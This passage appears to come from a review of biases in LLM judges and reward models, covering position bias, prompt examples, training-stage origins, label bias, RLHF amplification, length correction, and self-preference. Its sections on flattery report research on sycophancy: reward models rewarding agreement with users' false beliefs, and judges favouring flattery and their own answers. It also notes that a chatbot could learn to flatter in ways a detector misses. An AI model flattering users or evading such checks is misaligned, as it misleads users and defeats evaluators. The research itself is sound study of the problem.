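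The same researchers trained judges to give consistent verdicts. Their method collects several replies to each order of the answers, rewards correct choices, and adds a reward when the choices in both orders match. They then tested the trained Llama judge by changing only the letters or only the order. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, 79.0% of verdicts favoured the same answer after the letters changed, and 45.5% did after the order changed. Place also mattered more than letters on MT-Bench and RewardBench, but letters mattered slightly more on a fourth benchmark. We can't infer the untrained judge's preferences from these figures, because the training always moved letter and place together and may have reduced one preference more than the other. But the figures show that a judge can keep a substantial preference for a place after its preference for a letter has become fairly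 small.

### Examples in the prompt

Whoever writes the judge's prompt can also introduce a preference for one answer token. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* recommended putting a few solved examples in the prompt because they are easier to check for bias than the training data. The advice is reasonable, but examples with unbalanced answers add a bias of their own. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues had already found that adding five examples made a model that had avoided C favour it, though the changes followed no clear pattern across models.

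Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured how the examples in a prompt affect a judge that accepts or rejects answers. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, read a question about a video, a reference answer and another model's answer, and replied "Yes" if the two answers matched and "No" if they did not. Its prompt contained four solved examples. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and varied only the examples. They then compared the judge's acceptance rate with the consensus of two human annotators, whose disagreements were settled by another LLM.

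| Examples in the prompt | NExT-QA: judge accepts (people: 56.5%) | MSVD-QA: judge accepts (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Mostly positive examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. Mostly negative examples did not lower the judge's rate. Most of the extra acceptances were mistakes. On NExT-QA with mostly positive examples, the judge accepted 66 answers that people rejected and rejected 7 that people accepted. A benchmark of this kind reports the judge's acceptance rate as the graded model's accuracy, so an evaluator could easily mistake the rise for an improvement in that model.

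A human marker might also become more lenient after seeing mostly good work, and could have a reason to, since the examples suggest that most answers are correct. But the same reasoning should make the marker stricter after mostly bad work, and the judge did not become stricter after mostly negative examples. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to produce the token "Yes" and that positive examples raise its probability further, while negative examples first have to overcome that tendency. Their figures give this explanation limited support, because the tendency is hard to see with balanced examples, where the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four cases.

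The researchers did not record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would have tested the idea directly. They also used only one judge and one skewed set in each direction, and the mostly positive set contained a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single example showed the same pattern, with acceptance rates 5 and 7 points higher when the example was a "Yes" than when it was a "No". Balancing the examples is a sensible precaution for now, although the reason for the asymmetry is unknown.

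### How the architecture makes order matter

Letters and examples explain why a judge prefers a token, such as "B", but not why it favours a position, such as first. To explain that, we have to look at how a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, processes a prompt.

In each layer of a transformer, attention rewrites each token's representation as a weighted mix of the representations available to it. A causal mask hides later text from each token, so information from the first answer can affect how the model represents the second, but not the reverse.

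There is also a less obvious effect, which builds up over the layers. Take three tokens and suppose that each one gives equal weight to everything it can draw on. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three. But the second token is now half made of the first, while the first is still only itself. In the next layer the third token mixes these mixtures, and the first token's share of it becomes

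$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{11}{18}\approx 61\%.$$

The second token's share is 28% and the third's is 11%. After one more layer, the shares are about 79%, 18% and 4%. Earlier tokens have larger shares even though the third token gives them no extra weight, because every later token includes information from them and so they reach the third token by more routes.

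Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this. In an attention-only network with a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. This doesn't happen in real LLMs, partly because they also carry each token's own representation forward around the attention step, which the proof leaves out. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its strength.

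Position encodings usually pull the other way, because the common ones tend to weaken attention over distance. Wu and colleagues work this out for a simple encoding that lowers the attention score by $m$ for every token of distance. After about $t$ layers, the influence of a token $x$ places back is roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes through the layers and grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Influence therefore peaks at a distance of $x^{*}=t/(e^{m}-1)$, where $t$ is the number of layers. With 32 layers and $m=0.1$, the peak is about 304 tokens back. Doubling the layers doubles that distance, and doubling $m$ instead cuts it to about 145. Rotary encoding, which most current LLMs use, has a gentler decay but the same trade-off.

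An optimum at some distance, unlike a rule such as "prefer the first" or "prefer the last", could fall on either answer, depending on how long the answers are and what text surrounds them. This would help to explain why one model favoured the first answer in one study and the second in another, and why Zarei and colleagues could reverse the preference by moving the article being summarised.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to test the theory. Each network was given eight labelled items and then a new item, and had to output the label of the item that matched it. The items were random vectors, and the match appeared at every position equally often. The trained networks still favoured early positions, and more so when they had more layers. The training data contained no human text or ratings, so a preference for a position can arise from the architecture alone.

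Training data can add to it. When the researchers put the match at the beginning or the end of the training sequences, with equal probability, networks with position encodings came to do well when the match was at either end and poorly when it was in the middle. This closely resembles the curve psychologists get when they ask people to recall a list of words. Psychologists usually attribute the human curve to memory, because people rehearse the first words more and still have the last ones in mind. The network, however, had access to every item when it answered. It produced the curve because attending to both ends worked on the training data and the position encodings let it locate them.

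It is less certain how far this carries over to full-sized judges. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues compared judges from one model family, Qwen 1.5. The smallest, with 1.8 billion parameters, was right in 36.3% of pairs when the better answer came first and in 66.2% when it came second. The largest, with 110 billion parameters, favoured the first answer instead and was right in 87.2% and 75.7% of pairs respectively. Larger models usually have more layers, so the theory predicts this shift toward the first answer. But the 4-billion-parameter judge favoured the second answer even more strongly than the smallest one did, and the models differ in more than their number of layers.

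### What happens when a judge can't tell the order

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, changes both components to make a judge's output independent of order. For a pair of answers, it works as follows.

1. The tokens of each answer may draw on the whole of the other answer. Within an answer the causal mask stays, because otherwise the model would lose the order of the words.
2. The method calculates how strongly each answer attends to the other before any position encoding applies, and divides by the length of the answer that receives the attention. Without this division, the researchers found, position bias turned into length bias.
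3. When the model processes an answer, PINE treats that answer as the last one in the prompt and places the other before it. When it processes the text after both answers, including the verdict, it places the more strongly attended answer closer.
4. This happens in every layer and every attention head, so no trace of the original order reaches the output.

The gains were uneven. With PINE, Llama-3-70B scored 87.6% on reasoning questions, almost the same as the ordinary judge scored when the correct answer always came first (87.8%). PINE therefore matched the benefit of the favourable order without the evaluator having to know which order that was. Over all of RewardBench the improvement was only 1.4 points, and one of the nine models, Qwen 1.5 72B, lost about a point. Judging with PINE took roughly twice as long as usual, about the same as asking twice with the answers swapped.

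A simpler method than PINE also hides the order, by stopping the answers from drawing on each other and giving them the same position numbers. With that method, Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning questions, against 65.3% with no correction and 73.4% with PINE. So removing the order information is not enough to make a good judge. The judge also seems to need to read each answer in light of the other, which the standard architecture allows only for the later answer.

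If one-way reading is the problem, models that read in both directions should be less sensitive to order. Diffusion LLMs offer a possible test because their attention can run both ways. They fill in a whole block of text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. In November 2026 Casu and colleagues compared three diffusion judges with three standard judges of similar ability. The diffusion judges kept their verdict 3.4 percentage points more often when the answers were swapped (95% interval 0.8 to 5.9).

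This result is much weaker evidence for the prediction than it first appears. Casu and colleagues also sent each judge the same prompt twice, and on these questions the diffusion judges gave the same verdict both times more often, by 7.0 points. Their lead was larger with identical prompts than with the answers swapped, so greater general stability could explain the whole lead on swapped answers, without any effect from bidirectional attention.

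Much of the difference came from one standard judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed 116 of 438 verdicts when given the same prompt again. Averaged over all nine biases in the study, the diffusion judge led by 12.7 points in the pair that included Haiku, and by 1.2 and 0.2 points in the other two pairs.

DiffusionGemma still reads its prompt through a causal mask, and only the text it writes gets two-way attention. This makes the pair with the 0.2-point lead less revealing than it should be, given that DiffusionGemma was converted from the standard model that Casu and colleagues compared it with. LLaDA-2.1-flash, another diffusion judge, is also causal from block to block. The theory would not predict much advantage for judges like these, so the near-tie doesn't count against it. A proper test needs a pair of judges that differ in how they read the two answers, and this study had no such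 pair among the models whose design is public.

### How large is position bias in 2026?

Whether the preference is like a human order effect depends heavily on the judge. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues report these shares of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, before any correction.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 31.5% | 34.8% |
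| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 73.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 84.3% | 62.1% |

A judge that ignored the answers and tossed a coin would be consistent half the time. The Llama judge is well below that, so it must have had a strong preference for a place or its letter. Writing out its reasoning first raised its consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 68.2%. None of these models is near the frontier. The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested in October 2026 changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts when the answers were swapped, not counting random changes. Position bias is now a small problem for strong judges on ordinary pairs, but it is still serious for small judges, and difficult pairs can expose it in larger ones.

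Repeating the same prompt is an important control, because without it noise looks like bias. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) included this check in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with Soumik's paper. They tested 15 judges, now dated, on more than 100,000 comparisons. The better judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time when the prompt was repeated, but only about 80% of the time when the answers were swapped, so their inconsistency was mostly not random. The direction of the bias was less predictable than it would be in a person with a habit of favouring the first thing they read, since GPT-4 leaned slightly toward the second answer on one benchmark and toward the first on the other.

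Shi and colleagues also found that verdicts became less consistent as the answers came closer in quality. This supports the idea that judges choose by position when they can't separate the answers by quality, but their method produces part of this relationship. They measured the quality gap by the judge's own win rates and counted every inconsistent verdict as a tie. If a judge's verdicts were inconsistent on every pair, the win rate would be one half and the measured quality gap zero, even if one model's answers were far better. Better evidence comes from earlier work they cite, in which verdicts were more consistent when the two answers' scores were further apart.

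Two results from the previous section also seem to conflict on close answers. Soumik found almost no position bias when the answers were identical, while Zarei and colleagues found a lot when they were similar, and allowing ties mostly made the verdicts less consistent.

The same judge can produce both results. Its verdict depends on $d+b$ in one order and $d-b$ in the other, where $d$ is the difference in quality and $b$ is the advantage of being first. Suppose $b$ is 0.4 and the judge names a winner only if the total is above 1 or below −1, and otherwise declares a tie.

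- With identical answers, $d$ is 0. The totals are 0.4 and −0.4, the judge declares a tie both times, and the test finds no bias.
- With slightly different answers, $d$ might be 0.8. The totals are 1.2 and 0.4, so the first answer wins in one order and ties in the other.
- With clearly different answers, $d$ might be 2. The totals are 2.4 and 1.6, and the verdict is stable.

Without the option of a tie, this judge contradicts itself whenever $d$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4. With ties allowed, it is inconsistent when $d$ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 or between −1.4 and −0.6, where it declares a tie in one order and a win in the other. Together these ranges are twice as wide, so if the differences in quality are evenly spread, allowing ties doubles the number of inconsistent pairs, though each inconsistency is milder. Zarei and colleagues reported this kind of inconsistency.

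If this is roughly what happens, identical answers are a poor test for position bias, because a judge can prefer one position too weakly to stop it declaring a tie. This explanation would also weaken the suggestion that judges turn to position only when they can't tell two answers apart, since the judge in the example has the same preference in every pair, even though it doesn't change most verdicts. The result also depends on the measure used. If a judge favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, its average preference for the first position can be near zero, while a count of verdicts that change when the order is swapped includes both kinds of pair.

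Swapping the order of the answers remains the standard remedy, whatever the cause of the bias. An evaluator should not simply drop the pairs on which the verdict changes after a swap, because those are disproportionately the close ones, and dropping them makes the judge look more decisive than it is. Swapping requires more judgements as the number of answers grows, since each answer has to appear in each position at least once. Judges are also less consistent with longer lists. When Shi and colleagues went from two answers to three, the share of consistent verdicts fell from 82% to 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5.

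## Which stage of training produces the biases?

Architecture can explain why a judge prefers answers in a certain position in the prompt, but not why it prefers long, flattering or jargon-filled ones. It must have learned that preference in pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training. A developer can redo the later stages at a modest cost, but a new pretraining run is very expensive, so the stage affects how practical a fix is. The stage also matters for diagnosis, because preference labels record raters' verdicts and may pass on the raters' own biases, while pretraining text comes mostly from people who weren't grading anything.

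### Instruction tuning or pretraining?

Early evidence pointed to instruction tuning. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave models three tests from psychology before and after tuning. The test for the certainty effect offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option has the higher expected value both times, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The test for belief bias asks whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and people tend to judge by whether the conclusion is believable. The test for the decoy effect looks for a shift towards one of two products when a third is added that is clearly worse than that one.

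The bias score is the share of answers that pick the option favoured by the bias, minus the share that pick it in a neutral version of the test. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model errs in the same direction as people do.

| Test | GPT-3, before → after tuning | T5, before → after | Mistral-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
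| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, towards the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy effect, towards the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias grew in every model family, while the decoy results were mixed. The tuned GPT-3 model in the table had been trained on human feedback as well as instruction-tuned. A version with instruction tuning alone scored only 0.24 on the certainty effect, so training on human feedback may have contributed a good deal to the tuned model's score.

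However, a near-zero bias score before tuning is hard to interpret. A model that can't follow the problem answers more or less at random, and random answers show no bias. Tuning may have let a bias from pretraining appear by teaching the models to do the task. The researchers also had to test the two kinds of model differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but compared the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to a fixed set of answers.

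Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two explanations by swapping the instruction data. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which collects over 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each model on each dataset three times, producing twelve tuned models. The three runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new parameters.

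Each model was then tested for 32 biases. Most of the tests put the model in the role of a manager. The neutral version of the anchoring test asks what share of a resource to allocate, while the other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The distance between two models' lists of 32 scores measures how much their biases differ. Models that share an instruction dataset should have similar scores if the biases come from instruction data, whereas models that share a base should if the biases come from pretraining.

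The silhouette score measures this. For each model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over the models, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means no separation. Grouping by base model gave 0.104 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. Only the first differed significantly from chance.

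For example, OLMo's average score for belief bias on valid arguments was −0.20 after tuning on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after tuning on Flan, while T5's scores were 0.08 and 0.10. Changing the instruction data barely changed either model's score, but the two pretrained models were biased in opposite directions. OLMo's negative score means it accepted valid arguments less often when their conclusions were believable than when the arguments used invented words, which is the reverse of the human bias. Both models learned from human writing, so OLMo's reversed bias is hard to explain as a human heuristic learned from its training text.

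There is evidence for pretraining, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A silhouette score of 0.104 is close to no separation. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. When the researchers compared the models scenario by scenario instead of bias by bias, the scores for the two groupings were closer, at 0.066 and 0.034, and both beat chance. Some bias scores also depended heavily on the seed. In three runs that differed only in seed, T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring its own group, although its overall accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test didn't change.

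The design also has limits. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and this could exaggerate the base model's influence. They partly addressed this by testing six fully tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral, which also grouped more by base model than by instruction data. That still makes only four base models. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so "pretraining" here covers both. The tests also involve decisions, such as how to allocate a budget, rather than grading answers.

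Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out or alters. This would reconcile their results with those from 2023, though they infer the latent bias from tuned models and don't measure it. If they are right, cleaner instruction data will do little to reduce biases of this kind, and an evaluator who wants to avoid a particular bias would do better to try a different model family than another tuned version of the same base model.

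### What a reward model keeps from its base

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and preference training should then teach it what raters like. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the reward model also keeps preferences from the language model it was built from.

Researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work with the same method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

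To test for a general pattern, the researchers used word lists that psychologists have compiled for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the prompt, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma reward models did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not just giving high scores to familiar words.

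The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models underneath. They compared the probability that instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama gave to 82 nouns from the lists, and found the same split. They found it again in the pretrained versions, before any tuning. They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward in its own right. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to a token, its score is

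$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is than Gemma to write the token. The factor in front removes tokens that neither model would write, because their tiny probabilities can differ by a huge ratio. Out of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

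Next they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a public collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With a larger collection, the two models evened out after roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. In another group's pair of reward models, the gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs. That group had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

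The question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is an error. One-word answers are also far from what a reward model normally scores. But the experiment held the labels constant and still got different rewards, so the labels can't be the only source of a reward model's preferences. A developer who finds an unwanted preference can collect more labels or change the base model, and should check whether the preference existed before training on the labels began. Someone who combines several reward models to cancel out their errors should avoid taking them all from one model family.

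### What the labels teach

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at the preference labels themselves. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people chose between the versions, and the study used the majority choice. Four reward models and three LLM judges chose between the same pairs.

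The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose them about as often. Averaged over the five features, a model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Vagueness produced one of the largest conflicts, but the researchers supplied those human labels themselves and had already classed vagueness as a flaw.

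All four reward models had trained on Skywork, so the researchers could check whether these preferences came from its labels. They marked each feature in 2,500 training pairs, using a word count for length and a language model for features such as lists and jargon. If a feature had no connection with the labels, then in pairs where only one answer had it, that answer would be preferred half the time. The answer with a list was preferred in 65.5% of such pairs, and the answer with jargon in 54.4%.

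For only some of the features, this fits the idea that a model turns a slight bias in its labels into a strong preference. Length, flattery and vagueness were each linked about as strongly to the training labels as to people's choices in the experiment. People mostly preferred the shorter version, so the reward models' preference for length doesn't seem to come from labels that directly favoured long answers. It may come from the base model, or from other features that tend to occur with length.

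The researchers also tried to remove the preferences by adding training data. For each feature, they made between 500 and 1,000 new pairs by taking pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewriting the rejected answer to include it, and keeping the original choice as the winner. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to associate the feature with losing.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose it (points) | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% interval for the conflict |
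|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, which the reward models had favored much more than people did. Their preference for structure had already matched people's, and they had favored flattery slightly less than people did, so pushing them further away from either feature could only hurt. The method works as a correction when someone has first measured which way the model is wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues got good results by treating length, jargon and vagueness together and leaving structure and flattery alone. The reward models then chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs, still well above the 33.7%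 for people.

Fixing a bias with new labels doesn't prove that the old labels caused it, because new labels could also override a preference that the reward model inherited from its base model.

### How a lean becomes a rule

Reward models usually learn from pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that the first answer wins:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

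Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose that many pairs contain a list and an equally good answer in prose, and that the list wins 65.5% of the time, as in the Skywork sample. If $w$ is the extra reward for being a list, the average loss on these pairs is

$$-0.655\,\log\sigma(w)-0.345\,\log\sigma(-w).$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(w)=0.655$, which gives $w=\ln(0.655/0.345)\approx0.64$.

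Up to this point, the reward model matches the raters' preference for lists accurately. The preference becomes exaggerated when a developer uses the scores to pick winners. The list has the higher reward in every one of these pairs, so it wins 100% of the time instead of 65.5%. If a chatbot writes four answers to a question, each with an even chance of being a list, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be a list 15 times out of 16. The list bonus can also outweigh real differences in quality. An answer that raters would choose 60% of the time for its content has an advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, which is smaller than the bonus, so it loses to a slightly worse answer in list form.

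Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out in general. Under ideal conditions, training on a reward $r$ changes the chatbot's probability of giving an answer $y$ to

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training and $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. In the example, the odds of a list grow by a factor of $e^{0.64\beta}$. A chatbot that wrote lists half the time would write them 65.5% of the time at $\beta=1$, exactly matching the raters, and about 96% of the time at $\beta=5$. A developer can therefore limit the damage at this stage too, by pushing less hard, though at the price of learning less from the rest of the reward.

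A model can learn to favour a feature even when raters don't. If raters always choose the correct answer and never notice length, but the correct answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs, a reward model that can't check correctness will do best by giving the longer answer a bonus of 0.41. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls this leakage, because the irrelevant feature gets its value from a relevant one. The paper shows for a simplified class of models that collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, since the new pairs contain the same correlation.

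The researchers also showed the effect without human raters in *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and applies the same kind of loss to the chatbot itself. They trained a small Llama model to choose between two hotels, using data in which relevant facts, such as a hotel's rating, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as its street number. When they broke or reversed that correlation, the model chose badly because it had come to rely on the irrelevant facts. People have no mental shortcut about street numbers, so this kind of bias can arise without a human source.

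Their remedy is to add ties, meaning pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with each answer counted as the winner half the time. In the list example, adding as many ties as there are original pairs would lower the list's share of wins to 57.75% and its bonus from 0.64 to 0.31. Ties can shrink a preference towards zero but can't reverse it, which makes them safer than pairs in which the feature always loses. They work best where the model still has a strong preference. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) achieved similar reductions with fewer ties by choosing mainly those whose two answers the model scored most differently.

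Someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant. Treating lists and prose as tied would also remove the part of the format preference that readers share.

### Are the raters the real source?

One could reply that these biases are inherited from humans, because the raters took the shortcuts and the reward model copied the results. If so, helping raters judge better could still fix them.

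The first difficulty with the Skywork labels is that people supplied few of them. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the collection's 81,973 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied a slightly smaller version.

| Who or what decided the winner | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People, scoring how helpful each answer was | 7,221 | 9% |
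| A rule applied to human labels for harm and refusal | 6,709 | 8% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues write that human annotators chose the list in 65.5% of cases, but if their sample resembles the whole collection, another model made most of those choices. ArmoRM and GPT-4 may have learned their preferences from people. In that case, the bias is at least two steps removed from people, and each step could have exaggerated it or added something new. A developer using this collection would change at most a sixth of the labels by helping raters judge more carefully, and far more by replacing or correcting ArmoRM.

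The reply also works better for some features than for others, and it works best for lists. People in the experiment liked lists as much as the reward models did. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also found strong preferences for lists, bold text, links and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. A preference shared this closely probably did come from people, even if some judges take it further, as Soumik found with markdown.

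The reply mostly fails for length. In *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 report from Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, users talked to two anonymous models about whatever they liked and chose the better one. The analysis covers about 49,000 votes. After adjustment for the models' general strength, longer answers were slightly less likely to win. One standard deviation of extra length lowered an even chance of winning to 49%, while the same increase in how well the answer achieved the user's goal raised it to 56%. A language model scored the answers for goal achievement and flattery, so its errors affect the results for those two measures.

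Yet reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models despite earlier attempts to fix them. If today's users don't favour long answers, better raters won't remove the length bias. Older labels may contribute to it, and so may leakage, since longer answers often do contain more.

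An evaluator who can't retrain the judge can correct for length afterwards. The usual method, length control, fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts with the difference in length as one of the inputs, then calculates what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the model's length term accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. This correction works whatever the source of the preference, as does averaging over both orders to correct for position bias.

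Correcting for length can go too far, though. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide what a judge rewards into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. A chatbot whose answers are longer because they contain more information will lose some credit it deserves. Asking all the chatbots for answers of a similar length, as Zarei and colleagues did with summaries, avoids guessing how much of the extra length was padding.

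### Flattery

Raters do seem to be one source of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, analysed preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. In Prolific's data, one standard deviation more flattery raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 53% after adjusting for differences between models, and to 57% without that adjustment. A reward model trained on the raw votes would therefore learn a bonus for flattery more than twice as large as the one users give. Recording which model wrote each answer and adjusting for it in training would avoid most of the excess without changing any votes.

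It isn't clear which human shortcut would be responsible. Shapira and colleagues describe two possibilities. A rater may prefer an answer that sounds supportive without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that looks right. If the second is common, reward models should become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and a developer could reduce the problem by having someone else rate them. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture.

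They also work out when biased choices produce a biased reward. What counts is the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over one that corrects the user, and not how often agreement is the favourite. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous. The average is

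$$\frac{9\times0.41-4.60}{10}\approx-0.09,$$

so the reward model favours correction on average, although agreement was the more popular choice in nine pairs out of ten. Raters who react strongly to a few serious errors can outweigh a general habit of politeness.

Whether reward models favor agreement with the user varies from prompt to prompt. The researchers took factual questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer, or on which the user challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed received the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The reward models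 therefore didn't always reward agreement, but on a large minority of questions they would still train a chatbot to confirm the user's mistake.

LLM judges may favor flattery more than people do. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models, whose labels came mostly from other models, chose it slightly less often than people did. The three LLM judges are now old, and their developers have not published the preference data that would show where the difference came from.

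A developer who can't fix the labels can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Papadatos and Freedman found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues later calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than it was before. If every agreeing answer earned 0.3 more than every correction, the penalty would be 0.3. They assume that the developer can reliably tell which answers agree with the user. That is hard when the agreement is only implied, and a chatbot trained against a faulty detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

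## Do judges favour their own answers out of something like narcissism?

LLM judges tend to rate their own outputs above equally good outputs of other models. Unlike a bias towards length or flattery, this self-preference depends on who wrote the answer. Several researchers call it narcissism. The name would fit a judge that recognises its own work and rates it higher for that reason, but a judge could also favour its own answers without recognising them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists "LLM Narcissism" in its catalogue of evaluation problems, but explains it by judges giving high scores to text they would have been likely to write.

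Researchers have considered five explanations, and more than one may be true of the same judge.

| Explanation | Which answers should benefit | What should reduce the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | any answer the judge takes for its own, even wrongly | disguising the text, removing labels |
| Familiarity | any text the judge finds predictable, whoever wrote it | less predictable wording |
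| Shared style or training data | answers from related models too | putting all answers in one style |
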